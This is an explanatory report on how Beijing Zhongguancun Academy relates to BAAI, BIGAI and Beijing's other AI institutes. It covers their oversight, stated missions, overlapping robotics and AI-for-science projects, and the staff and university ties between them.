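# How Beijing Zhongguancun Academy relates to BAAI, BIGAI and Beijing's other AI institutes

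## The institutions and who oversees them

Beijing Zhongguancun Academy (北京中关村学院), or the Zhongguancun Academy, is a state-backed institution in Haidian, the university district in north-west Beijing. It trains doctoral students in artificial intelligence, who belong to partner universities and learn by working on research projects. It opened in 2024 alongside its sister institution, the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence (中关村人工智能研究院), or the Zhongguancun Institute, which develops technology and tries to turn it into products. Officials and newspapers usually call the pair 中关村两院, the two Zhongguancun bodies.

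Beijing already had two well-known AI institutes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院) is a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018 and known for its annual conference and its open models, which anyone may download. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI, 通研院) was founded in 2020 and works towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Public information about all four institutions comes mostly from the institutions themselves and from state newspapers, and is more reliable on names and offices than on achievements.

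The city's universities and national institutes have large AI laboratories too. Peking University set up its Institute for Artificial Intelligence in April 2019 as a unit directly under the university, according to its *Youth Forum*. Tsinghua University has an Institute for AI Industry Research, whose dean, Zhang Yaqin, told China Daily at its founding that it would focus on uses such as transport and healthcare. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a national body directed by Xu Bo, leads a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

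### New-type research institutions

BAAI and BIGAI are what Chinese officials call new-type research institutions (新型研发机构), state-backed bodies with more freedom over staff, topics and spending than universities or traditional state institutes. Beijing has ten of them, according to *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), a page on the city government's website. The first was the National Institute of Biological Sciences, and others work on quantum technology and brain science. Their researchers get stable long-term support and more say over their topics and spending. Evaluation is based on milestones over a long cycle.

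BAAI's early history illustrates this freedom. The municipal science commission and Haidian District launched it in November 2018, Beijing Daily reported. A later feature in the same newspaper, *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026), says BAAI's status let it choose its own research tasks and arrange its own research spending. That wording is the reporter's, but it appears among recollections by Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI's council. In October 2020 BAAI brought together more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies to build very large pre-trained models. City officials then approved extra money for BAAI to buy computing power, which Huang remembers as precious for China's timing. Eight months after the work began, the team released Wudao 2.0, a model with over a trillion parameters.

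BAAI could therefore choose a problem and recruit people from different institutions to work on it, but the size of the project still depended on the officials who controlled the budget.

BIGAI similarly presents itself in its brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence"), as a non-profit new-type research institution with support from the city, the science ministry and the education ministry. The brochure also describes a division of labour in which professors explore original ideas at universities with their students, an off-campus body such as BIGAI builds the platforms that combine those ideas into systems, and joint laboratories with companies work on putting the results to use. BIGAI and Peking University also share a state key laboratory, a status that the science ministry grants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, confirms that BIGAI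 had state backing from its founding in 2020 and openly aims at artificial general intelligence.

### The status of the two Zhongguancun bodies

The two Zhongguancun bodies are also new, state-backed and active in research, but official descriptions class the Zhongguancun Academy as a higher education institution rather than a new-type research institution. Beijing Daily called it a national-level new-type higher education institution (国家级新型高等教育机构) in its report on a visit by Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, on 17 July 2026 (online as 千龙网, *殷勇在北京中关村学院与中关村人工智能研究院调研时强调 聚焦人工智能赋能科学研究 打造全球人工智能创新策源地*, 2026). A year earlier, the state news agency Xinhua had used nearly the same term, "higher education research institution" (Cao, Zhao and Wu, *Teen AI academies pave way for China's next-gen innovators*, 2025).

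*活力中国调研行丨一条连廊连起产学研 北京打造全链条创新生态* (2026), a feature by the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), calls the Zhongguancun Academy a "new-type education and research institution". A few paragraphs later it says Beijing has ten "such" new-type research institutions, which blurs the distinction between the two categories. The newspaper's term deserves more weight because it classifies the Academy directly, in a report on an official visit, while the broadcaster's "such" only loosely connects two parts of a feature.

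The status of the Zhongguancun Institute is less certain. The report on the mayor's visit describes the institute's work but doesn't give its legal class. The mayor urged both bodies to work more closely with partner universities, new-type research institutions and leading companies. This is weak evidence that the institute is not itself a new-type research institution, because such an institution could also work with others of its kind. The institute has a council with a chairman, as BAAI does, which is slight evidence that it does belong to that class. It is safest to describe it as an applied research institute with city backing and leave its legal class open.

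The academy's founding year is more certain than the exact day. *Education Adapts to Technology, Talent Follows Industry Trends*, a translated Deep News feature from February 2026, reports that a selection test for doctoral students began in June 2024, on the first day of the national college entrance examination, at a Haidian technology park where the academy's future premises stood empty. Within three months the organisers had fitted out the buildings and chosen more than 300 students from 31 universities, which puts the opening at about September 2024. In the feature, Zhang Yaotian, deputy director of the Municipal Education Commission, attributes the academy's creation to the commission's wish for a broader break with traditional training than existing universities offered.

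| Institution | Founded | Founders or official backers | Head | Size | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Academy | 2024 | Beijing municipality, with 31 partner universities | Liu Tieyan, president | About 600 students; about 200 teachers and researchers and 120 projects across the pair (June 2026) | Train AI researchers and reform how they learn |
| Zhongguancun Institute | 2024 | Beijing municipality | Shao Bin, president; Liu Tieyan, council chairman | Staff and projects counted with the Zhongguancun Academy's | Develop frontier technology and bring it into industry |
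| BAAI | November 2018 | Municipal science commission and Haidian District | Huang Tiejun, council chairman | Over 260 people, 94 of them part-time (2021) | Support scientists working on the most fundamental problems in AI |
| BIGAI | 2020 | Beijing municipality, science ministry, education ministry | Zhu Songchun, president | Some 30 leading scientists recruited from abroad-trained ranks; total staff not included | Build general-purpose agents with core human cognitive abilities |

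These figures can't be used to rank the institutes by size. BAAI's figure from Beijing Daily is five years old, and CSET counted only the top scientists at BIGAI who had studied at leading American and British universities. The figures for the two Zhongguancun bodies are recent and come from Dong Bin, the executive vice-president of the Zhongguancun Academy, as reported in the Beijing Youth Daily article *北京中关村两院探索发展新范式* (北京青年报, 2026). Students proposed 11 of the 120 projects. The two bodies are also growing fast. 杜, 李 and 贾 (2026) reported for the China News Service, in *（活力中国调研行）中关村两院“乘法效应”培育AI新人才*, that about 330 more students would join in 2026. The Zhongguancun Academy also runs a school for teenagers, whose 60 pupils spend over 100 days a year there.

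### How the pair works

The pair's official description is "one body, two institutes" (一体两院). The Zhongguancun Academy concentrates on training and teaching, and the Zhongguancun Institute on technology and its transfer to industry. They write their joint name with a multiplication sign between the two parts, and Dong told 杜 and colleagues that they preferred it to a plus sign because each side should amplify the other. The Beijing Youth Daily compares the arrangement to a shop in front with a factory behind (前店后厂), a traditional phrase for a business that makes and sells its goods in the same place. The arrangement is meant to let a doctoral project become a product without leaving the organisation.

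Research leaders work for both institutions. Chen Kai heads embodied AI (AI that perceives and acts through a robot or a simulated body) and Wang Yue heads energy science. Chen and Wang also run companies that grew out of the institutions. Chen told CCTV News (央视新闻) that students join a project on their first day. A corridor connects their classrooms to a block of start-up offices three minutes away, so a student who runs into a problem at a company in the morning can take it to the laboratory that afternoon.

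The pair runs separate platforms for study and research, for incubating companies and for investment, according to 新京报's *活力中国调研行｜博士创业不到一年，AI产品用户覆盖28个省份* (2026), a Beijing News report. It has also set up 19 joint research bodies with industry. Hong Tao, a vice-president of the Zhongguancun Institute, said in the report that the aim is to organise people, projects and technology around real industrial demand from the outset, since classrooms and isolated incubators would not produce the same result. An education foundation in the Zhongguancun Academy's name owns a company called the Garage Platform (车库平台). 北京青年报 reported that when a start-up forms, the founders immediately settle where income from intellectual property will go and which shares they will donate. Settling this early matters because teachers may hold jobs in their own companies, and disputes over who owns an invention grow harder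 once it has a market value.

The shop and the factory overlap in both work and leadership. 北京青年报 describes the Zhongguancun Institute's task as bringing results to market, but the report on the mayor's visit also lists frontier research. In the Deep News feature, Shao Bin, the institute's president since 2024, contrasted it with company laboratories such as Google DeepMind and university ones such as the MIT Media Lab, and said it aims to be a shared platform for industry, universities and investors. Liu Tieyan is both president of the Zhongguancun Academy and chairman of the Zhongguancun Institute's council, according to 京报网's *北京将打造全球科学智能创新中枢！最新实施方案* (2026). Because the two share a leader, projects and a single staff count, they resemble one organisation with two names more than two partners.

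### The leading group and the municipal science commission

The Beijing municipal Party committee's leading group on education, science and talent (市委教育科技人才工作领导小组) ranks above the individual institutions. Chinese government commonly uses leading groups to coordinate departments that do not answer to one another. This one has its office in the municipal science commission.

Sources disagree about when the group began. 北京青年报 says it was created in March 2025 and calls it the first of its kind in the country, while Deep News gives the date as 15 April 2025. Both could be right if the group was decided on in March and formally started in April, though neither account mentions two steps. The two Zhongguancun bodies opened before either date, so the group cannot have founded them.

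By June 2026 the group had dealt with 36 major matters. The examples 北京青年报 gives are citywide measures: placing 48 new or urgently needed subjects at Beijing's universities, recruiting leading scientists on individual terms, easing the transfer of university research to companies, and helping recruits with housing and school places. None of them assigns research topics to particular AI institutes.

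The group issued a more direct instrument on 30 June 2026, a three-year plan for AI for science (the use of AI in scientific research). *北京重磅发布AI赋能科学研究实施方案* (华, 2026) lists 18 tasks under five headings, including laboratories that run experiments on their own, scientific models and shared research data. The municipal science commission leads the plan's implementation. *北京拟到2028年建成辐射全球的科学智能创新中枢* (陈, 2026) reports that the commission's deputy director, Liu Weihua, said it would turn the tasks into lists and projects and organise research institutes, companies and new-type research institutions to tackle them jointly. This gives the commission a way to divide work among institutes in this one field. Two and a half weeks later the mayor told the two Zhongguancun bodies to concentrate on the same field, and city departments and Haidian District to help them with computing power, data and space.

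The municipal science commission is also the closest thing the four institutes have to a common overseer. It helped launch BAAI, supported the creation of BIGAI, and houses the office of the group that coordinates the reform that includes the two Zhongguancun bodies. A shared patron can encourage cooperation, but this is not joint management, and each institute has its own head.

### Similar names

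Many unconnected organisations are named after Zhongguancun, Beijing's best-known technology area. The municipal science commission is also titled the administrative commission of Zhongguancun (中关村管委会). Zhongguancun Laboratory and Zhongguancun Development Group (ZGC Group), which builds science parks, are both separate from the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute. IASP's *New AI park in Beijing* (2025) describes a park that ZGC Group is developing with the district of Mentougou in the west of the city.

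The park developer ZGC Group set up a fund with BAAI for early-stage AI research and new companies, according to Beijing Daily's *Construction of an AI Tech Park in Western Beijing Underway* (2025). The fund is not evidence of a link between BAAI and the Zhongguancun Academy.

Translation adds to the confusion. Deep News refers to the Zhongguancun Academy as "Zhongguancun College", and the AI-for-science plan calls for a "National AI College" (国家人工智能学院). *北京力争到2028年建成全球科学智能创新中枢* (鲍, 2026) mentions the national college but does not connect it to the Zhongguancun Academy. The city's AI-for-science institute (北京科学智能研究院), under Li Xinyu, is a different organisation from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal research institution headed by Zeng Yi.

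## Do the institutes divide the work or duplicate it?

Beijing's AI institutes have different stated missions, which suggests that they divide the work. But several of them have similar projects, especially AI models for robots, so the city may be paying for some of the same work more than once.

### Stated missions

Huang Tiejun has said that BAAI should be "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" (Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, *Huang Tiejun*, 2025). The Wudao project fits that description, because a single university department would struggle to assemble as many people or as much computing power.

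BAAI also gives much of its work away. Huang told Beijing Daily that AI is a basic technology and produces more innovation when it is open. labindex's *BAAI*, an entry in an anonymous online directory, credits BAAI with FlagOS and BGE. FlagOS is software that combines different kinds of chips into one computing system, and BGE is a widely downloaded family of text-search models. Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) reports that FlagOS 2.0 was announced that March at a forum that also launched an open-source alliance. If other institutes build on these tools, BAAI supplies them more than it competes with them.

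BIGAI takes a different scientific approach. Its president, Zhu Songchun, argues that ever larger language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, will not lead to general intelligence. In an article that BIGAI and Peking University sponsored in the journal Science, reproduced on BIGAI's page *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, Zhu compares such models to parrots that repeat words. He wants something closer to a crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world. His "CUV" framework describes an AI agent by the cognitive architecture (C) that governs how it reasons and learns, its abilities (U), and the values (V) that give it motives. CSET, an outside source, also reports that BIGAI has chosen not to pursue very large language models and works on "small data, big task" research instead.

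The two Zhongguancun bodies train people and start companies. In Deep News, Shao Bin said the Zhongguancun Institute differs from Google DeepMind and the MIT Media Lab in being a shared platform. He had said at a forum in 2025 that such a platform was needed because AI technology was flourishing in China but revolutionary applications were still scarce (Zhang, 2025, *Nation's expertise in AI tech spotlighted*).

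These missions could complement one another. A doctoral student at the Zhongguancun Academy could start from one of BAAI's open models, develop it in a research project and turn it into a company through the Zhongguancun Institute, while BIGAI explored a different route in case the mainstream one failed. But Shao's distinction concerns who takes part in the research and Huang's concerns who else would do it, so neither reserves a subject for one institute.

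### Field by field

The overlap is easier to see in the projects. Many of BAAI's newest systems date from its June 2026 conference, which Zheng Cuiying (2026) covered for the China Securities Journal in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*.

| Field | Two Zhongguancun bodies | BAAI | BIGAI | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | A "model-as-software" project | Wudao; the Emu models, which combine text and images | Avoids very large language models | Some |
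| Embodied AI | PhysBrain 1.0 and 1.5 | RoboBrain 2.5 and RoboBrain Orca | TongTong; the Tongzhi Brain robot platform; OmniXtreme movement control | Strong |
| Simulated worlds | A social simulator on the scale of a billion agents | Physis-v0.1, which predicts changes in physical scenes | An "AI town" in which TongTong trains | Some, with different subjects |
| AI for science | Drug candidate Z212; energy research | OpenComplex2; the research agent AREX | Not part of its stated mission | Strong between BAAI and the Zhongguancun bodies |
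| Medical devices and diagnosis | A student project on breast surgery | A heart-scan agent built with Anzhen Hospital | Not part of its stated mission | Little |
| Software for other developers | A test kit for robot models | FlagOS and BGE | TongOS and TongPL, an operating system and programming language for general AI | Little |
| Start-ups | Incubation and funding in-house | Companies led by former project members; a joint fund | Joint laboratories with companies | Same aim, different methods |

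The case for duplication is an inference from these programmes. No named critic has accused Beijing's institutes of it, though Zhu comes closest. In July 2026 he told Tencent Tech, in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026), that fashion had moved from large models to agents, embodied AI and world models. He said there had been real progress, but also a great deal of relabelled and near-identical work. He added that buying chips and building computing centres wastes resources if nobody uses them well. Zhu was speaking about the AI industry as a whole, and he has an interest in the argument because BIGAI offers an alternative. BIGAI also works in these fashionable areas, and had launched a new engine for robots that March.

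### Embodied AI: PhysBrain, RoboBrain and TongTong

PhysBrain comes from DeepCybo (深度机智), a company Chen Kai runs alongside his post at the two Zhongguancun bodies. The first paper, *PhysBrain* (2025), lists the Zhongguancun Academy, the Zhongguancun Institute and DeepCybo among its authors' affiliations. Chen also led the work on version 1.0 and gave a Zhongguancun Institute email address, so the company's product and the public institutes' research are hard to separate.

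Robots often learn from recordings of people steering robot arms, which are expensive to collect. According to the *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), Chen's team began instead with first-person videos of people handling objects. AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, turned each clip into a structured record of the objects, their positions and the steps of the action, and another tool estimated distances. The models then wrote questions and answers from these records, which the team used to train Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba that takes in images and text.

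To make a robot controller, the team kept one copy of the trained model fixed to preserve its general knowledge and trained a second copy on robot recordings. The finished system takes camera images and a written instruction and produces continuous movements for the robot's arm and gripper.

The team tested PhysBrain on a real arm that had to pick up nine kinds of vegetable, with 50 attempts for each. It succeeded in 285 of 450 attempts. π0.5, a leading American system trained on the same robot demonstrations, succeeded in 212. On longer instructions, such as putting all the green vegetables in a basket, PhysBrain scored 45 out of 100 and π0.5 scored 31. Because both trained on the same demonstrations, this is a fair comparison of the complete systems. But they also differ in design, so the results don't prove that the human videos caused the gain. The team calls for more tests to isolate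 their effect.

BAAI's *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) also uses the Qwen3-VL architecture, but it mainly outputs plans and judgements. It takes ordinary images and an instruction, such as to water a row of flowers from left to right with the can 1 to 5 centimetres above each one. It then lists, in order, the points the can should pass through. Each point has two image coordinates and a distance from the camera, which a robot can convert into a position in space.

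RoboBrain also estimates how well a task is going by comparing images from before and after a movement. It scores a step forward as a share of the work that remained, and a step back as a share of the work already done. If a robot goes from 50% to 75% of a task, it has done half of the remaining work and scores 0.5. If it slips from 50% to 25%, it scores −0.5. This scale keeps the running total between 0 and 100%, and developers can use the scores as rewards when they train a robot by trial and error.

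In these versions the two systems could have worked together, with RoboBrain planning and checking movements that PhysBrain carried out. Later versions overlap more. DeepCybo's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), from September, answers questions about physical scenes, marks points and paths in images, and predicts what a scene will look like a moment later. Three months earlier, BAAI had released RoboBrain Orca, which centres on predicting physical states.

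DeepCybo also compared its model, PhysBrain 1.5, with BAAI's RoboBrain 2.5 on 28 tests of physical understanding. PhysBrain averaged 72.5. RoboBrain averaged 58.2, slightly below the 59.5 of an unmodified Qwen3-VL of the same size. DeepCybo scored every model the same way, so the results are more comparable than scores collected from separate papers. But it chose the tests, and it used a BAAI model from January instead of the newer Orca. On one pointing test, RoboBrain scored 10.6 and the unmodified Qwen3-VL 46.3, a gap so large that the test may have been a poor fit for the way RoboBrain answers. The comparison is good evidence that the two teams now compete on the same tasks, but weaker evidence about which team is ahead.

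BIGAI's TongTong (通通), by contrast, is a virtual girl who lives in a simulated world. She takes in conversation and events around her, forms goals from a built-in system of values, and responds by talking, planning and acting. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (何, 2026) describes her training ground, an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed indoor scenes and a city outdoors. When TongTong meets something she can't do, her main learning process can send a task to one of several specialised modules, and she can search for books and videos to learn from. BIGAI's own "Tong test" examines abilities and values, for example by observing how an agent responds to a baby crying on the floor.

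BIGAI rates version 3.0, released in March 2026, at the mental level of a child of five or six, by its own measure. This rating can't be compared with PhysBrain's vegetable-picking or RoboBrain's plans because no common test covers all three.

BIGAI's robot work overlaps more than TongTong does. Its Tongzhi Brain platform, launched in April 2025, is meant to give many kinds of robot a common decision-making core and movement control. One component, OmniXtreme, lets a humanoid robot perform backflips and martial arts kicks with a single algorithm, and Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) reports success rates above 90% on a variety of these movements. The team first trains a separate model for each movement, then combines the models and adjusts the result to the limits of real motors. Whole-body balance is a different problem from picking up vegetables,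 so for now BIGAI and DeepCybo mostly work on different parts of robotics. The clearest duplication is between DeepCybo and BAAI, which train models of the same size from the same Qwen family to understand the same kinds of scene.

### AI for science: Z212 and OpenComplex2

Z212 is a candidate drug meant to help the immune system fight tumours. Yu Feng's team at the two Zhongguancun bodies used AI agents to analyse data, find a biological target and check it. Yu told Deep News that the work took six months instead of the usual year, and that Z212 had a tumour suppression rate of 83.7% in mice, better than mainstream products.

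A rate like this normally compares average tumour size in treated and untreated animals, so it does not mean that 83.7% of the mice recovered. The result justifies further testing, but it does not establish that Z212 is safe or effective in people, and many drugs that shrink tumours in mice later fail in patients. Yu's account also omits the number of mice, tumour type, dose and comparison products, so the claim that Z212 did better is hard to judge. The time saved is equally uncertain. A year can only refer to the early design stage, since bringing a drug to patients usually takes many years, and a single project can't show how much of the gain came from AI.

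BAAI announced OpenComplex2, a life sciences model, in June 2025, according to labindex. Z212 is a single product, while OpenComplex2 is a tool that could serve many projects, so the mouse result has no counterpart on BAAI's side and doesn't show which institute does better science. The two could complement each other if Yu's team used BAAI's model to study drug molecules, but the public accounts of Z212 mention only the team's own design platform.

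The research agents are a closer match. BAAI's AREX is meant to help with a whole study, from reading the literature and designing experiments to checking results and writing the paper. Yu's agents handle several of the same steps for cancer drugs. The city's plan for 2026 to 2028 calls for a general research-agent platform that would run from literature searches and hypotheses to data analysis and conclusions, according to *北京市、2028年までに世界的な「AI for Science」イノベーション中枢の構築を目指す* (2026) in 人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. This platform would add to the overlap if the city built it from scratch instead of combining AREX and Yu's agents.

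### Two routes to start-ups

BAAI influenced Beijing's AI companies largely through people who had worked on its projects. The technical leaders and core researchers of its Wudao project included Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. Both companies now build some of China's best-known open models. Beijing Daily also links Wudao to ModelBest (面壁智能) and 深言科技, a language-technology company.

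The newspaper presents these companies as products of Wudao, but Zhipu was founded in 2019, a year before the project began. It is fairer to say that Wudao gave people who would shape the industry early experience of building very large models together. Huang calls the incubation of companies a by-product of BAAI's work.

Helping people start and build companies is a central purpose of the two Zhongguancun bodies. Chen told Beijing Youth Daily that his main worries when starting a business were money, staff and computing power. The two bodies let him keep his post and use their research and investment platform. They also found a chief executive for Wang Yue's energy company, 新烛时代, so that Wang could concentrate on the technology. They run an AI business school for students and staff, which offers practical courses and assesses early business ideas.

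The funding figures for this system are hard to reconcile. According to Deep News, more than 100 projects had raised nearly 200 million yuan in total by January 2026, at a combined valuation of about 1 billion yuan. In June, Beijing Youth Daily put the total at over 300 million yuan, but the same article says that two companies alone had raised a combined 400 million, with 300 million going to DeepCybo over three rounds and 100 million to 新烛时代.

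"Over 300 million" would be an odd way to describe 400 million, though literally true. The article does not explain the difference. The total may be older than the company figures, or it may leave out money that Chen raised before he joined the two bodies. Either way, if the company figures are right, two firms account for most or all of the reported funding, and the other hundred or so projects have raised little.

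BAAI gained influence by training people who then left, but it did not gain control of their companies. The two Zhongguancun bodies stay close to their companies and may receive donated shares. These ties help laboratory results reach the market, but they also give the head of a public research programme a commercial reason to continue it, even when another public institute is doing similar work.

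### What would show useful competition or waste

Parallel research makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, told the China Securities Journal that developers of world models, which predict how a scene will change, were following four main routes, all still far from a general model of the physical world. He said a laboratory could be stuck on one problem for three to five years or break through suddenly. That uncertainty makes it reasonable for the city to fund both BIGAI's agents with built-in values and BAAI's physical models. The case for parallel work is weaker for PhysBrain and RoboBrain, because they share a starting model and aim at many of the same skills.

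Even that overlap has had some value. BAAI published RoboBrain's code and trained model, so DeepCybo could test its own system against it, and DeepCybo has also published its test kit. Wang has called for common tests for world models. If BAAI and BIGAI ran their newest systems through the same tests, the city would learn something from paying for several systems.

Budgets would be the most direct evidence of waste, because they would show whether the city pays two institutes to deliver the same thing or private investors pay most of the cost of the second version. The public figures are not detailed enough to show this. labindex estimates BAAI's annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan but gives no source, and there is no comparable breakdown by project for the other institutes.

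Shared computing and data would also reduce the cost of running similar programmes. According to labindex, BAAI has begun building a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, with FlagOS joining them into one pool. The saving depends on whether BIGAI and the two Zhongguancun bodies will be able to use it. Sharing data may matter even more in robotics because recordings of real physical interaction are, according to Wang, extremely scarce. DeepCybo has gathered about 30,000 hours of human video for PhysBrain 1.5, partly from public collections and partly from its own recordings. If each institute builds a similar collection and keeps it private, the city pays several times for similar data.

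Joint project calls would let the city divide a problem among the institutes before it spends the money. The AI-for-science plan names six priority fields, including materials, medicine and quantum technology, and the municipal science commission could ask the institutes to bid together for parts of each one.

Once the research is done, customers can test which products work best. BIGAI wants to put its Tongzhi Brain into many kinds of robot, and DeepCybo trains PhysBrain for several robot bodies. If the same manufacturers try both, along with RoboBrain, they can choose the best one, and the weaker programmes will have a reason to change direction. But if each institute supplies only its own partners and start-ups, similar products could survive for years without anyone finding out which was worth funding.

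## Shared staff, students and papers

Beijing's AI institutes have closer ties to the city's universities than to one another. Several of their leaders are also professors, and their doctoral students are enrolled at universities. At least one researcher has moved from BAAI to the Zhongguancun Academy, and leaders at each institute once worked for Microsoft, but nobody appears to help run both.

### Posts held at the same time

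The strongest personal link between two institutes is a person who currently holds posts at both. That person has duties at each and can often bring students or equipment from one to the other.

Dong Bin, the executive vice-president of the Zhongguancun Academy, has held a senior chair at Peking University since January 2024, according to the university's profile, *Bin Dong*. The profile lists the chair as his current post, but it could have been written before the academy opened, eight months after he took up the chair. The introduction to LabIndex's *ZGCA*, an unsigned directory entry on the two Zhongguancun bodies, calls Dong a concurrent professor at Peking University, but the entry's staff list gives the university as a former employer. The university's own profile deserves more weight, so Dong most likely holds both posts.

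LabIndex also lists Tsinghua as a former employer of Li Guoliang, whom it names as a vice-president of the Zhongguancun Academy. But Li's Tsinghua page dates his professorship in computer science from December 2018 to "now", and the page is probably recent because it mentions his role in organising a 2027 database conference. His Tsinghua post is therefore well supported, while LabIndex is the only source for his vice-presidency.

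Liu Chenglin's position is less clear. ShanghaiTech University's undated profile, *Chenglin Liu*, describes him as a professor and vice-president of CASIA. LabIndex lists him as a former vice-president of CASIA and a current vice-president of the Zhongguancun Academy. Both can be right if he changed jobs after ShanghaiTech published the profile. He may still be a professor at CASIA, and he supervises a CASIA doctoral student at the Zhongguancun Academy.

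Shao Bin holds posts at both Zhongguancun bodies. He is president of the Zhongguancun Institute and a full professor at the Zhongguancun Academy, according to *Bin Shao*, a copy of his homepage. Zheng Shuxin, the institute's deputy director, describes himself in *About me* as an industrial adviser at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CASIA's parent body, and a guest lecturer there and at Tsinghua.

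BIGAI's link to Peking University is stronger because Zhu Songchun has held leading posts at both. He returned from the United States in September 2020 to found BIGAI. According to his biography in BIGAI's brochure, he also became dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology and of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he holds chairs at Peking University and Tsinghua. A shorter list of his titles in the same brochure omits the two deanships, so it is a little less certain that he still holds them.

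To involve Peking University in a Zhongguancun project, Dong presumably has to persuade the people who run his department. Zhu could approve a joint project as both head of BIGAI and dean. The partnership was also part of BIGAI's design. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes BIGAI as working with Peking University and Tsinghua. Since 2023 Zhu has directed the state key laboratory that BIGAI shares with Peking University, and BIGAI has a Beijing key laboratory for embodied AI with Tsinghua's Department of Automation.

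BAAI has the same kind of university ties. Huang Tiejun, who chairs its council, is a professor at Peking University. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, headed its academic advisory committee in 2024 while a visiting professor at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, according to the institute's newsletter, 清华AIR.

Peking University therefore employs leading figures from BAAI, BIGAI and the Zhongguancun Academy. They can easily meet there, but the university is large, and Dong is a mathematician while Zhu and Huang work in AI and computing. None of the eight Zhongguancun Academy leaders on LabIndex's list is also a known leader of BAAI or BIGAI.

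### Moves from one institution to another

He Zhang, an assistant professor at the Zhongguancun Academy, used to be a researcher in BAAI's Health Computing Group, according to his staff page, *He Zhang*. He works on generative models and on AI for quantum chemistry and molecular structure. He finished his doctorate in June 2024, so his time at BAAI was probably short.

A researcher who makes a move like this takes skills and contacts from one institute to the other. The move also suggests that BAAI and the Zhongguancun Academy compete for the same young scientists, since both want people who can apply AI to molecules, but one junior researcher changing jobs is not evidence that the two institutes cooperate.

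BAAI and Tsinghua have a closer connection through Ma Weiying, who once directed BAAI's health computing research centre. By 2024 he was a chair professor at Tsinghua and chief scientist of its Institute for AI Industry Research (清华AIR), which lists the BAAI post as a past one. BAAI and Tsinghua also had a joint centre for health computing.

In the first half of 2024 the joint centre finished testing two tools for finding drugs. DrugFM is a billion-parameter model of small molecules. DrugCLIP searches tens of millions of molecules within seconds for ones that might act on a chosen target. According to the newsletter, it is more than 1,000 times as fast as Glide, a widely used commercial program, though that comparison comes from the developers. Laboratory experiments then found promising compounds for a target linked to depression. The project is good evidence of cooperation because two institutions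 set up the centre and produced the tools together.

### The Microsoft Research background

Five of the eight Zhongguancun leaders on LabIndex's list came from Microsoft Research, where they worked on AI for science: Liu Tieyan, Shao Bin, Zheng Shuxin, Qin Tao and Liu Haiguang. Liu Tieyan was also an assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory. Shao founded research groups in computational biology and scientific computing, and Zheng led the company's work on large scientific models. Shao and Zheng confirm their own parts of this history on their homepages.

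BAAI also has a connection to Microsoft through Zhang Hongjiang, who co-founded Microsoft Research Asia in 1998, according to LabIndex's *Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江)*. Ma was executive deputy director of the same lab from 2009 to 2017.

A shared former employer is weaker evidence of a tie than a shared post. It gives people common acquaintances and work habits, but no authority over each other's institutions and no reason to keep cooperating. Shao and Zhang Hongjiang may not even have worked together at Microsoft Research Asia. They could have been full-time colleagues there for only about a year, since Shao received his doctorate in 2010 and Zhang left in 2011 to run the software company Kingsoft. The lab also trained so many of China's AI researchers that two institutes could both hire its former staff by chance.

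The Microsoft background helps explain whom the Zhongguancun Academy hires. He Zhang did his doctorate in a joint programme between Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft Research Asia, where Shao was one of his supervisors. He now works at the institution where Shao is a professor, and his email address is at the Zhongguancun Institute, which Shao runs. *Dr. Jingwen Fu* describes the same joint programme, which Fu finished in March 2026 before becoming an assistant professor at the Zhongguancun Academy. Shao's supervision of He Zhang is a more specific link than a shared employer, and may have drawn him away from BAAI.

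### Joint doctoral training

In joint doctoral training, a student is enrolled at a university but does research at a second institution, with a supervisor at each. Several of the Zhongguancun Academy's staff were once joint doctoral students at Microsoft.

Applicants to the Zhongguancun Academy take two unusual tests, which Dong described to 杜 and colleagues. One is an AI contest with open-ended problems that runs from eight in the morning to eight in the evening. The other is a hackathon in which randomly formed teams have 12 hours to think of a business, write a plan and present it. Each successful student has a home university among the 31 partners and joins a research project at the academy. Students choose the courses their research requires, which Dong compared to ordering single dishes instead of a set meal.

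One student, for example, enrolled as a doctoral candidate at CASIA in September 2024, supervised by a CASIA professor, and entered the joint programme at the Zhongguancun Academy the same month. At the academy, the student is supervised by Liu Chenglin and belongs to a project group on building large scientific models. The degree will most likely come through CASIA, where the student is enrolled. Liu himself came from CASIA, so in this case the programme extends an existing relationship. The student has also held internships at Lenovo and Tencent, so joint training doesn't require a student to spend the whole week at the two institutions.

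The arrangement also brings together students from different universities. The six who started the breast surgery project came from Nankai, Tsinghua, Beijing Institute of Technology, Beihang and elsewhere, and met at the Zhongguancun Academy, 北京青年报 reported. The academy gave them money, an industry mentor and regular progress meetings, according to 央视新闻.

In September 2026 新京报 reported on a lecture for more than 300 new students and called the venue "National AI College (Beijing) — Beijing Zhongguancun Academy". This suggests that the national college in the city's AI-for-science plan is the Zhongguancun Academy under a second name, or at least shares its premises. A national college might one day enrol students and award degrees itself, which would make it less dependent on the partner universities.

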